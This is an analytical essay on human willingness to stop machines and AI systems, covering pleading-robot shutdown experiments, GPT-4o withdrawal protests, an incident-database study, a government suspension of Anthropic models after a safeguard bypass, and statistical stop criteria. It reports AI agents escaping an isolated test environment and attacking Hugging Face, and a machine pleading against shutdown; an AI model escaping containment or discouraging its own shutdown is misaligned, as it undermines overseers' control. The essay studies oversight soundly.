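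Both habituation and rarity predict the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study, because each harmless prompt is another repetition and also more evidence that danger is rare. If someone starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one is dangerous is 1/(n + 2) after n harmless ones. That is 14% after five and 1.9% after 50. A sensible person would therefore relax somewhat, but 1.9% is still above the first section's 1% threshold for approving a command unread. Real developers would start with a much lower estimate because they know most commands are safe.

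Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which is needed to explain the decline. If they refused 3% of these early in a session and 0.5% later, their sensitivity, d′, would be about 0.93 at both points, and the whole decline would come from a change of threshold. If they refused 3% throughout, d′ would fall from 0.93 to 0.24, which would suggest that they had largely stopped reading. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, so testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early, for instance by working faster.

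Neither explanation accounts for the early failures. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session, before they had had much time to get used to the study's prompts. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work. If not, something other than habit must explain most of the misses.

Rarity also poorly explains the results of Dissanayake and colleagues, because four of each participant's six tasks contained a defect, two of them silent. Participants also had little time to become habituated over six tasks. Skill mattered more, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Skill can't be the whole explanation, since even the advanced group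 left 43% unfixed, and it can't easily explain why the testers in Anthropic's study got worse within a single session.

People also improved when they learned about their mistakes. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and their fix rate for silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose better ones. They may have learned that defects were common, how to look for them, or both. Developers who approve commands rarely get such feedback. Most approvals have no visible consequence, so a developer who never reads the prompts will usually see the same results as one who reads them all.

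The drop from 50% to 9% after one correct task is the best evidence that a vivid cue matters, but it is also the weakest result statistically. If it holds up, it suggests that people check when something has just gone wrong and soon stop. Knowing about failures elsewhere doesn't seem to have the same effect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. The survey can't show whether the knowledge or the habit came first, but it doesn't support the idea that alarming stories make developers more careful. Bail judges, by contrast, became stricter for a few shifts after a shocking case in their own court.

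A permission prompt shows a dangerous command in full, but in the same box and with the same button as the harmless ones. The danger may be obvious to someone who reads and understands the command, but it is a silent hazard for someone who has stopped reading. To separate the four explanations, researchers would have to show people of known skill the same dangerous command with and without a conspicuous warning, and independently vary how many prompts came before it and how many of those were dangerous.

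## People asked to switch off a machine that objects

Researchers who study how people treat robots have run experiments in which a person can switch off a harmless robot that pleads to stay on. Leaving the robot on endangers nobody, so the emotional cue changes while the hazard stays at zero, much as in the clean tests described in the first section. This is nearly the opposite of a permission prompt, which looks much the same whether the command is harmless or dangerous. The robot's pleading also discourages a stop, whereas a loud bang or a shocking video encourages one.

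### A pleading robot and a dial

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) paired each participant with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The two played Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden colour code, as teammates for eight minutes. The researchers varied whether the robot's suggestions were good or bad, and whether it asked kindly to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. They told participants beforehand that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality.

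After the game, an experimenter told participants by walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, and the robot began to plead. Participants had to turn a dial, and the robot's speech slowed as the dial turned. All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, but some took much longer than others.

| Average time to switch off | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bad suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
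| Good suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant, though the effect of intelligence only barely so (p = 0.048). The interaction between the two traits was not significant, although the robot that was both clever and pleasant seems to stand out. The groups had only 8 or 11 people each, and Bartneck and colleagues warn readers to treat the results with great care. The robot pleaded in every condition, so the experiment can't show what effect the plea had.

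### The same robot with and without a plea

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) added the missing comparison in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao joked and talked about itself with half of them and kept strictly to the task with the rest.

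A voice over the loudspeakers then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao stayed silent for about half of each group. To the rest, it said "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 (30%) left Nao on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 to 42 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Among those who switched Nao off, people who had heard the plea waited 10.0 seconds on average, and the others waited 4.7 seconds.

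Friendliness had no significant effect on whether people left the robot on, although the researchers had expected a friendly robot to be harder to switch off. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reports that, among people who heard the plea, about a quarter of the 21 who had met the friendly Nao left it on, compared with over a third of the 22 who had met the businesslike one. Also contrary to expectations, people waited longer after a plea from the businesslike robot (14.4 seconds) than after one from the friendly robot (6.2 seconds).

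Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people need longer to make sense of an emotional outburst from a machinelike robot. If so, their hesitation before switching it off reflects surprise much more than affection. The standard deviation was 15.4 seconds, so a few very slow people may also account for much of the 14.4-second average. People who liked the Nao robot more felt more stress afterwards, but they didn't hesitate longer.

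The 14 people who left Nao on explained why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because it had said it was afraid, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three correctly said they had a free choice. Two were curious whether it would keep interacting with them, two worried about doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

### When people had instructions to switch it off

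In a Hungarian follow-up, *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), researchers told 106 students at the outset to switch Nao off after completing a task, rather than leaving the choice to them. When the students moved to do so, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. Thirty-five students (33%) left it on.

The researchers had predicted that people who worked with Nao as equals would give in more often than those who supervised it. They found no significant difference, with 34% of equals, 29% of supervisors and 36% of a third group, who had only talked to Nao, leaving it on. But supervisors who rejected its plea did so faster, and those who accepted it took longer. *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (Őrsi, 2024) reports average pauses of 8.8 to 45.2 seconds across the groups.

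People who felt tense after the plea were more likely to leave Nao on. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants filled in the tension questionnaire afterwards, and one item covered whether they had been unsure about switching the robot off. In a direct comparison, people who switched it off and people who left it on did not differ in their negative attitudes towards robots. Such attitudes did predict switching it off in a statistical model, but the researchers chose that model after trying several versions.

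The 33% also overstates how many people defied the instruction. It includes participants who told the experimenter, behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching Nao off was safe and, according to the paper, they then did it. In a control room, asking a supervisor about a strange message would often be the right response.

Őrsi's conclusion that about a third of people will obey such a plea regardless of context is too strong. It rests on two laboratories that both tested students with Nao, and only Horstmann's team in Germany included a silent robot. Bartneck's experiment also counts against it, because nobody refused even though the shutdown was supposedly permanent. By the rule of three from the robotaxi section, the true refusal rate there was probably below about 8%. The studies differ in the robot, the instructions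 and what counted as leaving it on, so it is hard to say why the results diverge.

### What the hesitation measures

Bartneck and colleagues took hesitation as a sign that people saw the robot as partly alive. According to Riddoch and Cross's *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (2021), Bartneck later conceded that this assumption had no empirical basis. Riddoch and Cross told participants to hit Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, stopped them before they could, and asked what they had been thinking.

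In the 65 usable interviews, people described feeling for the robot, but also worrying about the cost of the damage, not believing the instruction, needing time to take it in, and feeling pressured by the experimenter's authority. The experiment's main manipulation was whether Pepper's lights flashed in time with the participant's heartbeat or out of time with it, and this made no difference to how much people liked the robot or how long they hesitated.

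A machine doesn't need a face or a voice to provoke such reactions. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws beside an industrial robotic arm for about two minutes and then press its off button. When the arm's motors all cut out at once, most students described it as if it had died. When it folded slowly inward before shutting down, most said it had gone to sleep. The movement came after the button press, so it can't have influenced the decision to press, though it might affect how readily someone presses the button next time. A gentle shutdown would be a poor choice for an emergency stop because the folding takes time.

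Research on chatbots has come close to reproducing this situation. In an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent it a farewell and read its reply. They then rated their reactions, including how curious they were about what it would say next. Curiosity, rather than compassion, may explain why some people hesitate to switch off a machine, as two of Horstmann's participants showed. But saying goodbye ends only the person's own conversation. A closer test would let people shut down the model itself, and would vary only whether it pleaded.

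### How a plea could prevent a necessary stop

Horstmann's comparison shows that an emotional cue can discourage people from stopping a machine as well as prompt them to stop it. Someone who responds to emotional cues may therefore stop a harmless machine that makes an alarming noise and leave a dangerous one running because it pleads. Training operators to be less easily alarmed would help with the first mistake but could make the second worse.

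Guilt might make an operator less willing to stop a machine without making them worse at recognising danger. Under the threshold rule, if a needless stop carries a loss of 1 and a missed hazard a loss of 99, the operator should stop the machine when the probability of harm reaches 1%. If guilt makes a needless stop feel five times as bad, the threshold rises to 5/104, or 4.8%. The operator then lets the machine keep running when the probability of harm is between 1% and 4.8%.

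The experiments can't show how large this effect would be in a real emergency. Nao was a small laboratory robot, and participants lost nothing by leaving it on, so even slight unease about switching it off was reason enough not to. The same people might switch it off at once if it were about to injure someone. However, *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* cites research in which people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans if they attributed feelings to it. Sacrificing a robot to save people differs from stopping one that endangers them, but the finding suggests that the reluctance doesn't always disappear when human lives are at stake.

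This reluctance is not necessarily a mistake. Some of it may be politeness, since people tend to apply social rules to machines that behave like people, and it is rude to ignore a plea. Some may be moral concern. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that people routinely exclude AI systems from moral consideration but show some concern for their welfare, and more when a system's autonomy or capacity for experience is emphasised. Some people think this concern is justified. If a machine could suffer from being switched off, that suffering would count as a harm of stopping it. But Nao's plea was not evidence of suffering, because the researchers had written it and played it by remote control.

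### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

ChatGPT users resisted on a much larger scale in August 2025, when OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default and removed GPT-4o for most of them. Within hours, thousands protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

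On 29 January, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). It said it had earlier restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said it was now retiring GPT-4o because newer models had improved in style and warmth, and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI gave no safety reason for the retirement, and developers could still use GPT-4o in their own software.

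The 0.1% is a small share, but it amounts to about 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If OpenAI's figure is a share of all ChatGPT users, the share was higher among the paying users who could select the model.

The safety concerns in these accounts come from other people. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. If the warning is right, the hazard is silent, because a warm and flattering reply gives the user no reason for alarm.

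*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also suggests reading the protest as grief and not as a rational judgement about lost capability, but the posts are more mixed. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X, dated 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described practical dependence, such as a work routine built around it, and 6% did both. Many users were also angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and put 15% under experiences with GPT-4o and 10% under user rights and AI governance. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese commenter reports crying all morning, and an English-speaking one complains that the new version struggles with reasoning. None of these samples represents ordinary users, since people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post.

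The August reversal shows that users' attachments and habits can help undo a withdrawal within a day. OpenAI had presented the removal as a product update, unlike the government-ordered withdrawals in the next section, so the reversal doesn't show that feeling overrode a safety decision. But a company that withdrew a popular model because it was harmful could face the same protest, perhaps led by the users most at risk. Before the final retirement, OpenAI adapted newer models to what users missed and then gave 15 days' notice, which is more than a company can give when the hazard is urgent.

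## Which harmful AI systems get stopped: the incident record

Most of the stops described so far were either famous or staged for an experiment, so we can't infer much from them about how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) looked at a broader set of cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out what had stopped each system, if anything had.

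### How two language models coded the incidents

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, with a median date in 2024. Perez, a law professor, used 80 of them to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400. For each incident, both models read the same summary and up to eight reports, and neither saw the other's answers. They had three main questions:

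1. Was the AI system central to the harm? Perez dropped 187 incidents in which it wasn't, which left 1,213.
2. What stopped the system, if anything?
3. Could someone have stopped it, and if not, what was missing?

The models gave the same answer in 91% of cases on the first question, 80% on the second and 60% on the third. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, respectively. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but agreement on the third question was still weak.

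Perez fixed the questions before the coding began. The procedure for settling disagreements was set after both models had finished and Perez had looked at where they differed on 200 incidents, but before anyone applied it to the full set. Perez settled some disagreements by hand and others with six written rules. The rest were decided against the article's thesis, so an incident counted as stopped if the models disagreed about whether a stop had happened.

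Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were hard or high-stakes, and changed the coding of five.

### Four in five incidents had no stop

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%). Counting the contested cases as not stopped raises the share to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, it is 83%.

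| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

Built-in cut-offs account for 13% of the 241 stops. In nearly all the others, a company, regulator or court had to decide, usually with more time than a test driver or pilot has.

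The definition of a stop is hard to apply consistently. Perez doesn't count a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of one running into a small child, because the harm was already over. But Perez does count Uber's suspension of testing after the fatal crash in Tempe, although that harm was over too.

When someone stops a system before it does harm, there is often nothing to report, so we can't conclude from the database that people miss 80% of hazards. Suppose people face 1,000 hazardous episodes and stop the system in time in 600 of them. If 5% of those stops and half of the 400 failures reach the database, it will contain 30 stops and 200 failures. The stop rate will appear to be 13% when it is really 60%. The database also omits most needless stops, so nobody can use it to calculate a false-alarm rate or d′.

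### Autonomy, or the means to stop?

Perez classed a system as agentic if it pursued an objective over several steps and acted on the world with limited human supervision. Self-driving cars and patrolling robots met this definition, but automatic emergency braking didn't. Perez classed systems that helped a person make a decision as assistive, and the rest as non-agentic. Systems with more autonomy were stopped more often, and differences this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p < .001).

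Perez also recorded whether a stop had been available. In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system wasn't stopped, someone could have stopped it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the technology or legal authority was missing. The article doesn't report how often people used a stop when they had one, but readers can calculate this from Perez's counts.

| System | Incidents | Stops | Stop rate | Incidents with a stop available | Share of available stops used |
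|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 17.6% | 345 | 45% |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 22.9% | 151 | 32% |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 31.7% | 85 | 45% |

When people could stop a system, they did so equally often for agentic and non-agentic systems. On these figures, agentic systems had a higher stop rate because someone could stop them in 71% of incidents, compared with 39% for non-agentic systems. This is plausible, since a robotaxi fleet has one operator and often needs a permit, while copies of a fake video can spread across many websites.

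However, the result depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez's rules treat fake videos and similar AI-generated content on platforms as cases where nobody had the legal authority to stop the system, even if the platform could have removed the content. Claude cited this rule in 331 incidents. If all of them were non-agentic and were instead counted as cases where someone could have stopped the system but didn't, the 45% for non-agentic systems would fall to 23%. So we can't tell from the record whether people are more willing to stop autonomous machines.

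The autonomy label is also the least reliable of the descriptive labels. If 18 of the 38 stopped agentic systems were actually non-agentic, the two groups would have about the same stop rate. That many errors seem unlikely, because Perez settled the contested labels by hand, and stops still became more common as autonomy increased among the incidents that both models had coded identically. Two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, so the result may not apply to software agents.

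People sometimes fail to stop a machine even when the hazard is obvious and the stop button is within reach. In Perez's simplest example, which involves no AI, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

### Type of harm is not severity

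Perez also found that adding the type of harm to a model that already included autonomy didn't significantly improve its prediction of stops (p = .10). The types are economic, societal, informational and physical, and each includes both trivial and terrible outcomes, so this result doesn't show that people ignore hazard. Physical harms in the database, for example, range from the scrape and minor bruising of the child in the shopping mall to the death of a Tesla driver.

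Among AI systems at the same level of autonomy, physical harms were stopped somewhat less often than other harms. This could be because a crash is over before anyone can interrupt it, while a defamatory chatbot can keep running for months.

The database also overrepresents vivid minor harms, because minor harms usually make the news only if something about them is striking, while serious harms get reported anyway. Minor harms in the database will therefore tend to be more vivid than serious ones, even if severity and vividness are unrelated in the world. If people mostly stop systems after vivid incidents, the database could make them seem to care less about serious harms than they do.

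### Separating wariness from real risk

Perez says the evidence can't show whether institutions are wary of autonomous machines or whether those machines are more dangerous. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure four things:

- **Hazard.** Engineers who don't know whether anyone stopped the system would estimate how likely it was to cause further harm, and how much, from what was known at the time.
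- **Salience.** Other raters would score what the decision-makers had seen, including any video, an identifiable victim and earlier news coverage. Later coverage shouldn't count, because a stop is itself news.
- **Availability.** Legal and technical experts would establish who had the means and the authority to stop the system.
- **Unreported incidents.** Company logs, insurance claims and mandatory reports would supply cases that never reached the news.

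Among the cases where a stop was available, the researchers could then fit

log-odds of a stop = a + b₁ × hazard + b₂ × salience + b₃ × autonomy.

If b₃ is clearly positive when the model omits hazard and falls to about zero when hazard is included, people stop autonomous systems more often because those systems are more dangerous. If b₃ stays positive, wariness of autonomous systems becomes a more likely explanation, although the engineers may have missed some of the danger. The salience coefficient, b₂, would show whether people stop systems more readily after vivid incidents than after equally dangerous plain ones.

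An AI incident on the day of an election or an earthquake gets less news coverage for reasons unrelated to its hazard. If officials are less likely to stop the systems involved in such incidents, publicity probably influences their decisions.

The study would need far more data on autonomous systems. Researchers need about 160 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between stop rates of 30% and 45%, but Perez had only 120 agentic incidents in total.

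### Few laws say when to stop a running system

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain some binding requirement to stop a system or make stopping possible. Only three of these, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or restricting its use. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve or when the system may restart.

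The conditions for stopping an AI system often depend on the company's own judgement. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that don't. One lets Korean agencies request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The other lets a Vietnamese authority act against systems that were in use before the law took effect if it determines that they could cause serious harm.

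American law has nothing comparable. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents but give nobody the power to interrupt the model. Perez's nearest American example is a California labelling rule. If a customer alters a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours. A bill introduced in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but it hasn't become law. When the US government wanted to stop two AI models in June 2026, it used export controls.

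### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary, and the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency replied that it was possible to strip away the model's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

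According to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials phoned Anthropic at 1 pm on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. That afternoon the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

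The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official says the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, although Anthropic describes a bypass of Fable. Fortune (2026) reports that officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives a second reason, the fear that China could use or copy Mythos.

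Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

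Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its models back. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. The bypass had also led Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. The government hasn't published the directive or a specific finding. According to S&P Global, a Commerce Department official, Kessler, told a member of Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

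Anthropic's comparison matters because stopping a model prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't cause with other tools. If s is the share of the harm they could still cause, the threshold from the first section becomes C / (C + (1 − s) × L). With C = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1% when attackers have no alternative and about 17% when they could still cause 95% of the harm.

The NSA's concern was broader than the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A minor bypass may mean a more serious one is possible, and the model behind the safeguards was more capable than those in Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The disagreement is over how likely a narrow bypass is to lead to a broad one, and neither side has published an estimate.

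### Alarm, distrust and the restart

This case doesn't look like a reaction to a vivid event, since there was no victim or video and the main evidence was a technical report that the NSA helped review. The government's distrust of Anthropic may have mattered more. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the issue. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's claim that the company's response had damaged the government's trust.

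Distrust can be relevant to hazard, as it was when Cruise didn't tell regulators about the dragging. A developer that dismisses a valid warning may also be slow to fix the next problem. But if Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor, its resistance was weak evidence of danger.

The order also addressed only part of the stated hazard. It covered only foreign nationals, though an American could use the bypass just as easily. That limit better fits the concern about Chinese access. The government may simply have used the power it had. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort".

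No one published a formal condition for restarting the model. On the first day, an official told Axios that it had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

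The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The new filter alone doesn't explain the restart very well. Anthropic's comparison suggests there was little to fix if the danger came from the reported technique, and blocking that one technique would barely reduce the chance of a broader bypass. The government's tests, its improved defences or Anthropic's promises may have mattered more, but officials haven't said which of these they required.

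Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for bypasses. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easy the technique is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first criterion. The draft doesn't specify a score at which a company or a government should withdraw a model.

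## How to write stop criteria that do not depend on vividness

The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting would become a stop criterion if they specified which score leads to withdrawal and who acts on it. Vividness has the most influence when people decide this after an incident, with the footage in front of them. Several methods move part of the decision to a calmer time, but each has its own weakness.

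### A test with its limits fixed in advance

Suppose a regulator decides that one incursion into closed lanes per million miles is tolerable and four are not. (These rates are invented.) If the regulator checks the record every week and stops the fleet once the rate looks significantly too high, each check adds another chance of stopping it because of bad luck. Applying an ordinary 5% significance test ten times as data accumulate gives roughly a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

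The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, allows for constant checking. It compares how well the two rates explain the record so far. If incursions happen independently at a steady rate of r per million miles, the probability of n incursions in T million miles is proportional to r^n × e^(−rT). Dividing the probability at a rate of 4 by the probability at a rate of 1, and taking the logarithm, gives an evidence score:

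score = n × ln 4 − 3T

Each incursion adds 1.39 to the score and each million miles subtracts 3, so it takes about 460,000 clean miles to cancel one incursion.

The regulator then chooses two error rates, such as a 5% chance of stopping a tolerable fleet and a 10% chance of clearing an intolerable one. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, gives Wald's formulas for the limits. At these rates, the regulator stops the fleet when the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and clears it when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

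| Record so far | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One incursion at the outset | 1.39 | Continue |
| Three incursions in 1 million miles | 1.16 | Continue |
| Three incursions in 0.4 million miles | 2.96 | Stop |
| No incursions in 0.76 million miles | −2.28 | Accept as tolerable |

A viral clip of an incursion adds nothing to the score. The test is also fast. *AgentAssay* cites a theorem that no other test with the same error limits needs fewer observations on average, provided the true rate is one of the two rates being compared. In this example, the test needs about 0.9 million miles on average to reach a decision on an intolerable fleet, while a fixed-distance test would need about 2 million.

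But a long good record can hide a new problem. If the test never ended, a fleet with ten incursions in 10 million miles would have a score of about −16, and it would take 14 more in quick succession to trigger a stop. The regulator should therefore end each round when the fleet passes and start the next one at zero. The 5% then applies to each round, not to the fleet's lifetime. A tolerable fleet takes about 1.2 million miles per round, so it would be stopped needlessly roughly once every 25 million miles.

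*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test that limits the chance of a false alarm to α over a whole deployment of fixed length. The test averages the evidence ratio over many possible failure rates, all worse than the acceptable one, and ends the deployment when the average reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit. The limit holds even if the system's tasks aren't independent, as long as the chance of failure on each task never exceeds the acceptable rate.

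Any such test depends on what counts as one event. Three Waymos entered the closure near Burlingame on the same day. If the regulator counts three incursions, the score rises by 4.16 and the fleet stops at once, but if it counts one closure, the score rises by 1.39 and the fleet keeps driving. Counting closures fits the assumption of independence better, but it matters more that the regulator chooses before the incident. Otherwise people who want or oppose a stop can get their way by arguing about the count.

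### Severity, and the single catastrophe

When the harm could be severe, the regulator should accept more needless stops in return for fewer misses. If it accepts a 20% chance of stopping a tolerable fleet and a 1% chance of clearing an intolerable one, the upper limit falls to 1.60 and the lower limit to −4.38. Two incursions within 390,000 miles then trigger a stop, and a fleet needs almost 1.5 million miles without an incursion to pass.

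High stakes also affect whether the fleet should be running when the test begins. Suppose officials initially think there is a 10% chance that the fleet is intolerable, or odds of 1 to 9. A score of 2.89 multiplies those odds by 18, making them 2 to 1, so officials who waited for that score would not stop the fleet until they were 67% sure. If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, they should stop it at 1%, and their initial 10% already exceeds that. They should therefore start the fleet under close supervision and release it only when the score reaches the stricter lower limit, which would reduce the 10% to about 0.14%.

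A single catastrophe needs its own rule because the score ignores severity. An incursion adds 1.39 whether the car knocks over a cone or kills a worker. A separate test for deaths, set with much lower rates, would not help, because the score for one event depends only on the ratio between the intolerable and tolerable rates. If that ratio is still four, a death also adds 1.39, and a single death can never trigger a stop.

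The extra rule might halt the affected service after any death or life-threatening injury while the software was in control, until investigators have found the cause. An investigation can reveal a hazard that no count would show, as it did with the faults in Uber's pedestrian detection. A death is vivid, but severity is also part of hazard. The rule should specify the injury and the software's role, and apply whether or not anyone filmed the incident. Because it will sometimes stop a fleet that was only unlucky, it should also set a deadline for the first findings.

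### Precursors of harm

Incursions are precursors, events that tend to come before harm and happen much more often. If 1% of incursions injured someone, a test that counted injuries would need about 93 million miles on average to reach a decision on the intolerable fleet, a hundred times as many as a test that counted incursions. At the 400,000 freeway miles a week assumed earlier for Waymo, that is four and a half years instead of just over two weeks.

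AI developers can also base stop criteria on precursors. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment, and 700 of them attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards that include isolated environments for research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. This is a good trigger because it doesn't depend on the model doing anything alarming online. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, although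 that wouldn't have helped much during the four days when the company didn't know the agents were its own. Monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The main weakness of precursors is that they can stop predicting harm. If an update taught robotaxis to recognise cones but not workers with flags, incursions might fall by three-quarters while the danger to workers hardly changed. Companies can also improve the count without making anything safer. California now requires reports of hard braking, and a company could have fewer to report if it made its cars brake less hard, even when they need to. Counting close approaches to other road users as well would expose this.

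### Planted threats in airport screening

Unlike the methods so far, which are used to determine when to stop the machine, planted hazards measure how well a person makes that decision. A supervisor who knows which hazards are fake can calculate the operator's hit rate directly, without waiting for a real hazard or guessing what would have happened.

The idea is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace its principles to a 1964 discussion by Donald Broadbent of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports call their version threat image projection. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets out the requirements, and Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works in practice:

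1. The screener logs in with a personal identifier.
2. The system selects 1–4% of passengers' bags and inserts a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun, knife or other banned item at a random place in the image. It gives no warning.
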